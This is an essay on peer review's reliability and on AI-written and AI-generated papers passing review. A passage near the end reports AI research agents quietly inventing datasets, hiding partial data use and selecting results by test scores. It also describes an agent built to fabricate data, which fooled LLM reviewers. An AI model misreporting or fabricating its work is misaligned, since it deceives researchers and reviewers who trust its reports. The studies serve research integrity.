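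Agreement on rejections was much higher, mostly because the committees rejected most papers. In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it 85% of the time. Two committees that each rejected 77% of papers at random would agree on 77% of their rejections, so the real committees again closed only about a third of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The count of 580 also includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

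Better evidence that committees judge weak papers more reliably is that a more selective conference would have made more arbitrary choices. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights", and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that if the conference had accepted only such papers, the committees would have disagreed only 8% less than they would by chance, compared with 35% less at the actual cut-off, where 23% of papers were accepted. Accepting about a third of papers would have left the figure at 35%.

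Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern in citations seven years later. Rejected papers with higher scores tended to gather more citations, though the correlation was weak (0.22), and accepted papers showed no significant correlation (0.05). Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation, and citations are a crude measure of quality. Still, one rejected paper has gathered more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

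Their statistical model helps to explain the difference. It splits each score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

After correcting for leniency, they estimated a variance of 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal opinion, so about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Averaging three reviewers reduces the opinion part to a typical error of about 0.65 points on the conference's ten-point scale (the square root of 1.27/3). A paper whose shared quality is two points below the cut-off would then be accepted about once in a thousand tries, and one a quarter of a point below would be accepted about 35% of the time. Opinion therefore makes little difference to clearly weak papers. Few papers are that far above the cut-off, so the choice among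 good ones depends heavily on who reviews them.

Much of the disagreement was over borderline papers rather than missed errors. When the organisers asked the chairs responsible for disputed papers about the disagreement, 48% of responses said the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had overlooked. NeurIPS eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered them fatally flawed, but they could have been accepted if only one committee had reviewed them.

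Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021, and the consistency of its reviews did not visibly fall. That counts against the assumption in Bergstrom and Gross's model that a growing load makes reviews noisier, though the 2014 sample may be too small to show a moderate change. But NeurIPS recruited more than 8,000 reviewers for 2021, and a journal that can't find enough reviewers may be unable to do the same. Consistent reviews can also be inaccurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references.

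### Why fabricated results get through

A careful reader could find the planted errors in the manuscript itself. Fabricated data may not leave visible errors, so the detection rates above probably overstate how often reviewers would catch competent fraud. Smith's editorial lists the inability to detect fraud among peer review's known defects.

*(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on errors in epidemiology, notes that reviewers seldom have the data or analysis code and wouldn't realistically have time to check them. Its example is a relative risk reported as 1.70 when the true estimate was 1.07. Both numbers look plausible, and a paper may contain dozens of such estimates. In the BMJ trial, untrained reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, which is enough to read it closely but hardly enough to redo the analysis.

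Reviewers also assume good faith, because most odd-looking numbers are mistakes and it would be reckless to accuse a colleague of fraud over one. They usually ask for clarification instead. That lets honest authors correct their mistakes, but it also lets dishonest ones learn which detail looked wrong and fix it before submitting to another journal.

### How much another reviewer helps

Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching a particular error, close to the rates in the planted-error studies. If *n* reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7ⁿ, so the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That is 51% for two reviewers and 66% for three.

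Reviewers share training and habits, and they miss some kinds of error far more often than others. Schroter and colleagues found that biased randomisation was the easiest error to spot, noticed by more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers, while reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. A preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress found that BMJ reviewing dealt well with errors in the studies themselves but was much less likely to catch errors in the "mental model", roughly the theory that a study takes for granted.

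To illustrate the effect of shared blind spots, suppose half of all errors are easy to catch and half are hard. Any one reviewer has a 55% chance of catching an easy error and a 5% chance of catching a hard one, so the average chance of catching an error is still 30%.

| Reviewers | Caught if every error is equally hard | Caught if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
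| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

Three reviewers together catch nearly all the easy errors but miss most of the hard ones. Seven more reviewers would raise the share caught only from 53% to 70%. If an error is invisible in the manuscript, as good fabrication is, each reviewer has almost no chance of catching it, and adding reviewers barely helps. A journal would do better to find someone who checks more than the manuscript, such as a statistician with access to the data. Editors must also act on what reviewers find, which 16 of Bohannon's journals failed to do.

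### Recognising a machine author

Readers differ in how well they can tell that a machine wrote a text. In an early test, *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023), researchers read a mixture of generated and real abstracts. They recognised 68% of the generated ones and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones.

People who know the tools well can do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested readers on 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one, even though some of the machine-written articles had been altered to evade detection. Readers who rarely used such tools did little better than guess. However, these were general articles, and the readers had no other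 task. A reviewer checking a paper's methods may pay less attention to its style, and may be reading a human draft that a model has polished.

It is also easy to ask a model to replace the familiar cues of AI writing with those of a human writer. In *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) had two recent models write 1,000 peer reviews in the style of an experienced human reviewer. Their instructions asked for phrases such as "I think", references to particular pages, uneven sentences and the occasional tangent. They tested software on the reviews, so their study doesn't show how many editors would have been fooled. None of these tests measured whether readers could find errors.

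### What review does besides catching errors

Defenders of peer review argue that it improves papers even when it catches few errors. Purcell and Davidoff, in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, compared seven articles in Annals of Internal Medicine with the versions first submitted. They counted 206 substantive changes, about 29 per article. Nearly half added missing information, often about a study's limitations, which helps readers judge the study. Only 7% corrected inaccuracies. However, the changes came from editors as well as reviewers, and the sample was tiny.

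The other defence is that peer review deters bad work, since authors who expect criticism may check their papers more carefully or never submit their worst ones. The planted-error studies couldn't measure this, because the researchers inserted the errors after the authors had finished. Smith wrote in 1997 that there was good evidence of peer review's deficiencies and poor evidence of its benefits, partly because nobody had compared it with publishing without review. Rejection is also a mild penalty, because a rejected paper can still be published elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other venues.

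Imperfect reviewers can still deter authors from submitting unsound papers when submitting takes a lot of effort. Suppose an unsound paper would have a 40% chance of acceptance if nobody noticed its fatal flaw, and two reviewers together miss the flaw 49% of the time. Its chance of acceptance is then just under 20%. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, an author who values publication at five times the effort of submitting won't submit a paper with less than a 20% chance. If AI halves that effort, the threshold falls to 10%, and the author submits the paper even though the reviewers are just as likely to catch the flaw.

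## The loss of effort and good prose as signals of quality

When writing takes less work, authors submit papers they would once have held back. It also changes what an editor can learn from submissions. An editor deciding whether to desk-reject a paper has no time to check the analysis, so the decision depends heavily on whether the authors write well, know the literature and seem to have taken care. Economists call such features signals, meaning that they are easy to observe and people use them to infer something that isn't, in this case the quality of the work.

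### What makes a signal informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an employer can trust a qualification that any applicant is free to acquire. Acquiring it must take capable applicants less money or effort than it takes others, and the difference must be large enough that only the capable ones find it worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies to submissions. Let *B* be what an author gains when an editor takes a paper for careful work. Looking careful separates sound papers from unsound ones if

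cost for a sound paper < *B* < cost for an unsound paper

A signal of quality can fail even if good authors still need less effort to produce it. Suppose getting a paper accepted is worth ten days of work to a team. A team that did its study properly needs four days to write it up convincingly, while a team that didn't needs 15 because it has to hide the gaps. Only the first team finds this worthwhile, so the editor can trust a convincing write-up. AI then cuts the writing time to one day for the first team and two for the second. The unsound paper still takes twice as long, but both times are now far below ten days, so both teams submit convincing papers and the editor can't use the writing to tell which study was sound.

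No real signal separates sound papers from unsound ones perfectly. In the earlier example of 300 sound and 700 unsound submissions, suppose 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones are well written. Then 63% of the well-written papers are sound. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, only 31% of the well-written papers are sound, barely more than the 30% an editor would get by picking submissions at random.

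### Job applications after ChatGPT

The clearest evidence comes from hiring, where researchers can observe both the effort behind an application and its outcome. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers bid with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it.

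Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the post and writing a proposal. Those who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Raising the tailoring score by one standard deviation helped applicants as much as lowering their bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250.

By mid-2024 that figure had fallen to about $15, and the average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write.

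Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing from proposals. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so these figures describe a complete loss of the signal, which has not happened.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members an AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. Across 5.8 million bids, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so workers who still wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. Employers relied more on workers' records, and the correlation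 between replies and reputation scores rose by 22%. Overall hiring and job completion did not measurably change over the following five months.

An editor sorting manuscripts is in much the same position as these employers, although, unlike in this market, reviewers eventually read the whole paper. The closest thing the editor has to a reputation score is the authors' names and institutions.

### What happened to prose in research papers

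Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, and SSRN, which mostly hosts social science and law. They flagged abstracts whose vocabulary resembled that of text rewritten by GPT-3.5. They counted authors as AI adopters from their first flagged abstract onwards, and compared adopters' output with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

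AI adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. AI may not have caused all of this rise. Someone who posts many papers has more chances to be flagged as using AI, and people may start using it when they already have a lot to write. Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish cause.

They also measured how complex the writing was, using a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers with no sign of AI, those in more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, those in more complex prose were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same pattern.

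An editor who knew which papers were AI-assisted could still use the reversed signal by trusting elaborate prose less in those papers. Without that knowledge, the opposite trends in AI-assisted and other papers partly cancel out. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, since two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same paper. And reviewers who dislike the style of AI writing would produce the same reversal.

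### One journal's submissions

Most studies cover only the papers that authors post or publish. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), who formed the AI task force of the management journal Organization Science, could examine everything the journal received. Their data included 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the abstracts and the reviews. Pangram scores each text by how much of it appears to be AI-written.

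Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023. The earlier period already includes ChatGPT's first year, so the full increase may be larger. Papers that came in after ChatGPT's release fared as follows:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
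| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did not visibly hurt a paper's chances, but papers with heavy use did much worse. Editors rejected most of the heavy-use papers before review. Even among papers that reached reviewers, about 10% of those with the heaviest AI use were invited to revise, compared with 21% of those with the lowest.

The link between AI use and rejection disappeared when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, so it doesn't show that AI made any particular paper worse. Authors whose papers tended to do badly anyway seem to have used AI more heavily. Authors may also use AI to polish a weak paper in the hope of rescuing it.

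For now, heavy AI use is itself a sign of low quality, but it probably won't remain one. Cohen, in *AI is flooding peer review*, points out that much of the text likely came from older models, whose habits were easier to spot. Ordinary AI use is also spreading to good papers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) states its main finding in its title.

The two studies of papers both found that AI-assisted text scores as harder to read on the Flesch Reading Ease formula, but they disagree about whether that is a virtue. Gartenberg and colleagues report that prose got worse, with average readability falling by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Kusumegi and colleagues describe AI prose as polished and complex. At Organization Science, readable papers were slightly less likely to be rejected without review, so its editors apparently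 weren't impressed by complexity. Neither study measured whether the writing was clear to a specialist.

By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews also showed some AI use. Reviews with more AI use were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data, but they had no detectable effect on decisions.

### How congestion feeds itself

As effort and good prose become weaker signals of quality, reviewers have to do more of the sorting just as submissions rise. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, a heavier load makes reviews less accurate, and less accurate reviews attract more papers. The journal has a fixed number of places to fill, so when strong papers are accepted less often, weaker ones take some of their places. Authors whose chances of acceptance were just below the cut-off *c*/*v* (the cost of submitting divided by the value of publication) then submit too, which adds to the load again.

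The model's equations give a sense of scale for a journal with room for 20% of a field's papers, where publication is worth five times the cost of submitting and authors judge their own papers as accurately as reviewers do.

| | Share of authors who submit | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55% | 37% |
| The cost of submitting halves | 74% | 27% |
| Reviewers' errors also double in size | 90% | 22% |

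The journal publishes the same number of papers in every row, but in the last row reviewers have about 65% more to read. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) says that people call this loop the "review death spiral". It also reports that the machine learning journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days.

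The doubling of reviewers' errors is only an illustration, and the argument is weakest on how fast accuracy actually falls. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) also assumes, based on ICLR data, that reviews get noisier as the load grows. But NeurIPS, as described earlier, grew fivefold with no visible loss of consistency.

Bergstrom and Gross think the loop is unlikely, under reasonable assumptions, to run until every author submits every paper. They expect the system to settle at a higher load. But they argue that even a one-off surge would take a long time to fade, because overloaded reviewers' errors would keep attracting weak papers after the surge had passed. Readers could end up better or worse off. Authors misjudge their own work, so some of the extra submissions will be good papers that they would otherwise have kept back.

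Desk rejection is the obvious defence. In the model, a single journal that uses it well leaves authors, reviewers and readers better off. The loss of good prose as a signal matters most at this stage, because the benefit of desk rejection shrinks as editors' quick judgements become less accurate. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, as saying that AI slop often can't be recognised "by just skimming full text". Achim models the same problem and finds that once production is easy enough, the amount of verified knowledge can fall even if editors make the best possible decisions.

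Journals also share reviewers. Each journal gets the full benefit of a review it requests but shares the harm of tiring the reviewer with other journals, so Bergstrom and Gross expect journals to send out more papers for review than they should.

Organization Science has so far avoided the loop by finding more volunteers. It increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60, which kept the load per reviewer roughly steady. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. A less prestigious journal may not find as many volunteers.

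### Who gains when prose counts for less

Good prose was never a reliable signal of good research, because it also depends on how well the author knows English. In the example above, a sound team writing in its second language might need 12 days to produce a convincing paper. Because the benefit is worth only ten days of work, the team wouldn't try, and an editor would group it with the unsound teams. If AI cuts the 12 days to one or two, the team can compete.

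The output figures fit this account. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and affiliations to guess who was a native English speaker. Among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, adopting AI was associated with 43% more preprints on arXiv and 89% more on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 24% to 46%. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the difference is large. AI may help with more than wording, since adopters cited more books and slightly newer, less famous work.

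More output hasn't so far meant more acceptances, at least at Organization Science. Teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, and using AI didn't narrow the gap. If clumsy English had been the main reason for those rejections, AI should have helped. The editors may be responding to topic, methods or training instead, or to prejudice. More encouragingly, among papers that reached reviewers, heavier AI use was associated with more rejections for other teams but not for those based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries.

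Whether the change is fairer depends largely on what editors use in place of prose. If they turn to reputation, as employers did on Freelancer.com, newcomers from little-known universities could be worse off than when they were judged on their English. Kusumegi and colleagues raise this worry, and Peters and Ceci's results with invented institutions suggest it is justified.

Writing can also signal more than fluency. Galdin and Silbert scored proposals separately for tailoring and for general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for tailoring, but the study found no evidence that they would pay more for the general qualities. Tailoring was useful because it suggested that the worker had understood the job, but AI made both tailoring and fluency easy to fake. The equivalent in a paper might be a discussion that engages closely with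 earlier work. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that articles now sound better "but the underlying argument isn't quite there".

### How much of the growth comes from AI

Peer review was under strain well before ChatGPT. The number of published papers has grown about 5% a year since 1952, faster than the number of university teachers, according to figures that Bergstrom and Gross cite. Achim notes that at six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

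The 42% increase in submissions to Organization Science was measured between periods two years apart, so growth of 5% a year would account for about ten percentage points of it. Other shocks also affect submissions, which rose by 20% during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gartenberg and colleagues still attribute nearly all of the recent increase to AI, because submissions with little or no AI writing fell while the other categories grew.

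The rising share of AI-assisted papers is weak evidence that AI caused the growth in submissions. Many authors who would have written a paper anyway now use AI to write it, so the share would rise even if AI had added nothing to the total. The counts measure how many papers used AI, not how many would have been written without it.

A second, more convincing test involves the pressure to publish. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in 24 journals, including Organization Science. Some schools then published much more in those journals, presumably because they had started to reward it. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar earlier records but responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the more responsive schools rose by about 1.2 a year per school relative to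 the others. All of the difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%, and there was no matching drop in papers with lower scores.

So the extra papers came disproportionately from places where a publication was worth more, and authors used AI to write them. The effect is smaller and less certain without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, and how a school reacted in 2005 is a rough guide to what it rewards now. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) looked at 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and found that signs of AI writing were more common among first authors who posted preprints often and in crowded research areas. Both patterns fit the cut-off *c*/*v*, which falls when a school pays a bonus for each paper or a chatbot drafts one.

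## Machine-made papers that have passed review

Most of the authors discussed so far used AI to write up their own research. Some systems now do nearly everything, from the research idea to the finished PDF, and a few of their papers have passed human review.

### From a prompt to a paper

The best-documented system is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university partners. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe how it works. It does only machine learning research, where the whole experiment can run on a computer. Given a broad topic, it goes through six steps:

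1. A language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. A model writes and runs a script for a first experiment. If the script crashes, the system saves the error message for a later attempt to fix. If it runs, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images looks for problems such as missing labels.
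3. The system tries variations of the script, several at a time, and builds on those that a model judges most promising. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method one by one to see what each contributes.
4. It repeats the best experiments with different random seeds to get averages and error bars.
5. A model writes the paper in a conference's format, adds citations from the database, and revises the text and figures.
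6. An automated reviewer writes five reviews, and a model acting as area chair turns them into a decision.

The whole process takes from a few hours to more than 15 hours. The last step, automated review, is a weak filter. Among papers from 2025, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of those that ICLR had rejected. The NeurIPS committees described earlier made the same mistake about one time in six.

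### One paper at a workshop

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers tested the system's papers on human reviewers in 2025. They chose "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR workshop that welcomes negative results. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually for preliminary work. The organisers agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-made, but not which ones.

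The system produced about 40 ideas, and the team picked three. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the code or text, so the papers were machine-made, but people had done much of an editor's work by choosing the ideas and manuscripts.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, placing it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, because researchers had not yet settled whether such work belongs in the scientific record. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers therefore skipped the final review. The workshop never formally accepted the paper, though Lu and colleagues report that the organisers thought it would very likely have been accepted.

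The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, so a single acceptance is weak evidence that the papers were good. It is also weak evidence that they were worse than average, since three average papers would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time.

The successful paper reported that a penalty during training did not help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. When the team later examined the code, it found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, which undermines any test of how a network handles new examples. One of the paper's claims also contradicted its own figure. The two reviews that the team published mention neither problem. The reviewers could have seen the contradiction in the manuscript, but not the overlap.

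### Harder venues, and more human help

Main conferences are much more selective. ACL (2025), a leading conference on language technology, accepted about 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for its main programme. One of the accepted papers came from Zochi, a system made by the company Intology. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* calls Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review independently at a conference of this rank. "Independently" is generous, because people made the figures, checked all the results and code, and wrote the replies to reviewers.

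Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models scored the complete submissions on a six-point scale. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 also went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

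The models disagreed widely, with average scores of 2.3 from GPT-5 and 4.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the human expert's by 0.9 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the expert suspected that its authors had shown only their favourable results.

Authors also declared that AI had done at least 95% of every stage of the work in 23% of submissions, but in only 15% of accepted papers. This implies the conference accepted about 12% of these nearly autonomous papers and 21% of the rest. *The Denario project* (2025), whose system produced one of the 48 accepted papers on a laptop, counts only five of the 48 as fully AI-generated, whereas the declared shares imply about seven.

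A paper made with Sakana's newer system was accepted as a talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a success for AI as a collaborator, because researchers used the system to automate parts of their project and then edited and checked the paper.

The strongest results from a fully autonomous system come from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 research problems from recent publications at leading venues, and it beat the best human result on 86. Two AI reviewing tools rated its papers above the average for papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. No conference committee produced those ratings, but the team re-ran the code to confirm every reported number, which conference reviewers rarely do.

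AI agents did worse in a test that appeared in August 2026. According to 科技小蘑菇 (2026), in *智能的边界*, a column on the Chinese news site ifeng, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave leading AI agents six days and about $3,000 of model usage to investigate the questions behind two unpublished conference submissions. Human experts scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments strange and the conclusions too broad for the evidence. The agents stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

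Two papers are a small sample, but the type of task probably explains some of the contrast. Google's system had an existing result to beat, so it could measure its progress. The agents in the other test had to decide what counted as a good answer.

| System or event | Venue | Who judged the papers | What people contributed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | ICLR 2025 workshop | People | Chose the ideas and the best manuscripts | 1 of 3 scored high enough, then withdrawn |
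| Zochi | ACL 2025 main conference | People | Figures, checks and replies to reviewers | Accepted |
| Agents4Science | Its own conference | AI models, then people for the top 79 | From almost nothing to a large share | 48 of 253 accepted |
| The Agentic Scientist | ALIFE 2026 main conference | People | Ran the project, edited and checked | Accepted as a talk |
| ScientistTwo | None | AI models | Set the problems | Rated above accepted papers |

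None of these tests involved a journal. People wrote the *Nature* article about the AI Scientist, so its acceptance doesn't show that the system can write for *Nature*. Journals did accept ChatGPT's article on cheating and Diago's obstetric mathematics, both described earlier, but that work was far less demanding. Mathematics is a different case because a program can check an AI-produced proof.

### What the finished paper leaves out

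The overlap in the workshop paper's data is an example of a general problem. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested AI Scientist-v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, on an invented task, finding the hidden rule that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two classes. The task was new, so the systems couldn't have memorised answers, and the researchers controlled how hard each dataset was.

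Neither system seemed to train on the test data, but both sometimes made up extra datasets or used only part of the data without mentioning it in the paper. When they had to choose four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly among them until it had access to the best existing scores, and then favoured the easy ones.

The most serious flaw was in how the systems chose which results to report. Luo and colleagues gave them five candidate projects and reversed the ranking of the test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. Both systems changed their choices, though they should have ignored the test scores, which are meant to be a final check on a choice already made. A researcher who runs many analyses and reports only the best one makes the same mistake, and the published result looks better than it should.

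They then built an AI auditor and tested it on a balanced set of flawed and unflawed examples. It was right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with the code and logs. The study didn't test human reviewers, who also can't see a dataset that the manuscript doesn't report.

### Papers without experiments

In *BadScientist* (October 2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues used an agent that ran no experiments. Given a topic, it invented data, drew figures from it and wrote a paper. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the paper.

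The team used two cut-offs for acceptance. It set the stricter one so that the models would accept roughly 32% of real ICLR 2025 submissions, about the same share as the conference had. For a real paper scoring at the looser cut-off, there was an estimated 50% chance that people had accepted it.

| What the agent did | Accepted, stricter cut-off | Accepted, looser cut-off | At least one model raised integrity concerns |
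|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed very large improvements | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Compared its method only with weak rivals | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polished the presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All of these | 52% | 69% | 52% |

Most stings don't compare fabricated papers with genuine ones, but the stricter cut-off allows that comparison. Under five of the six approaches, the models accepted fabricated papers more often than real submissions. General leniency wouldn't explain that gap. The fabricated papers presumably did better because an agent that invents its data can report whatever results reviewers favor.

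The models also gave accepting scores to papers they had flagged for integrity concerns, much as some editors in Bohannon's sting accepted papers despite their reviewers' warnings. In three of the six rows, o4-mini gave an accepting score to every paper it had flagged.

The team then mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ones and asked the models to look for fabrication as they reviewed. The models gave more warnings, but acceptances across the whole set rose from 28% to 44% at the stricter cut-off. The team also had the models check the same 100 papers for fabrication without reviewing them. Across both tasks, the models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. o3 did best, when it was also reviewing, and caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. If one submission in ten were fabricated, about five out of six papers it flagged would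 be real.

No human reviewers took part, so the acceptance rates can't be applied to an ordinary conference. An expert might well have doubted the very large improvements that the models rated most highly. The reviewing models are also more than a year old. But the agent had no information about its reviewers and didn't attack them with hidden instructions, so a determined cheat could have done more to get papers accepted.

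### Accidental stings and invented references

Authors who don't disclose that a machine did their work are unintentionally testing peer review, but the public learns the result only if they leave a trace. In 2024 the Elsevier journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a paper on batteries whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The authors, reviewers and editor all let this through, which strongly suggests that they didn't read the first line closely but doesn't show whether the battery data are sound.

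Hallucinated references, which a language model has invented, are a more common trace, and software can search for them. At Agents4Science, a program searched the web for each reference. It found a match for every reference in only 44% of the complete submissions. An unmatched reference isn't always invented, because authors misspell titles and some old works aren't online. The search can also miss an invented reference whose title resembles a real one.

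A smaller share of papers at leading conferences have this problem. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, announced the results of its search through the 4,841 papers in the NeurIPS 2025 programme. Its software flagged suspicious references, and people then confirmed that at least 100 of them, in about 50 papers, were invented. Those papers made up roughly 1% of the programme, and several reviewers had read each paper. NeurIPS responded that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper.

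NeurIPS is right, but an invented reference is still a bad sign. It means that nobody looked up that source and that a language model probably wrote at least part of the bibliography. It doesn't prove that the authors were equally careless with their experiments, but it can make that more likely. In the earlier example, a conference accepted 180 sound papers and 70 unsound ones. If 0.5% of the sound papers and 3% of the unsound ones contained an invented reference, a paper with one would have a 70% chance of being unsound, compared with 28% for accepted papers overall. But a venue that checked only references would miss the 97% of unsound papers that had no invented ones.

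Invented references are also easy to remove. Nam and colleagues audited all 1,814 references in their system's papers and found that none were invented. Checking for invented references therefore mostly catches people who use AI carelessly.

### Paper mills

Paper mills were a large business before language models could write a convincing paper. *How big is science's fake-paper problem?* (Van Noorden, *Nature*, 2023) reported an estimate that 1.5–2% of papers published in 2022 closely resembled known paper-mill products. The estimate came from software that compares texts, so it would miss mills with an unfamiliar style and could include honest papers written to a formula. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles, many from special issues that mills had exploited.

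Richardson, Hong and colleagues estimated in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025) that suspected paper-mill articles were doubling every 1.5 years, while all scientific articles were doubling every 15. At those rates, the suspected articles' share of the literature would double about every 20 months, which can't go on for long. The growth began before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it, and some of it may reflect more people looking for fraud.

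AI mainly reduces the cost of producing the manuscript. Lu and colleagues put the cost of generating a paper at about $15 in *The AI Scientist*, their 2024 paper on the system's first version. That is about half a percent of the $2,949 publication fee that Diago's journal charged. A mill still has to find customers, pay fees and get past editors, sometimes by bribing them or supplying fake reviewers. Cheaper writing helps a mill most when it can submit many papers and pay only for those that journals accept.

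AI also makes paper mills' products harder to recognise. Mills used to reuse templates and disguise copied text with paraphrasing software, which turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". Investigators found thousands of papers by searching for such phrases, but a language model can rewrite the same paper many times in normal English.

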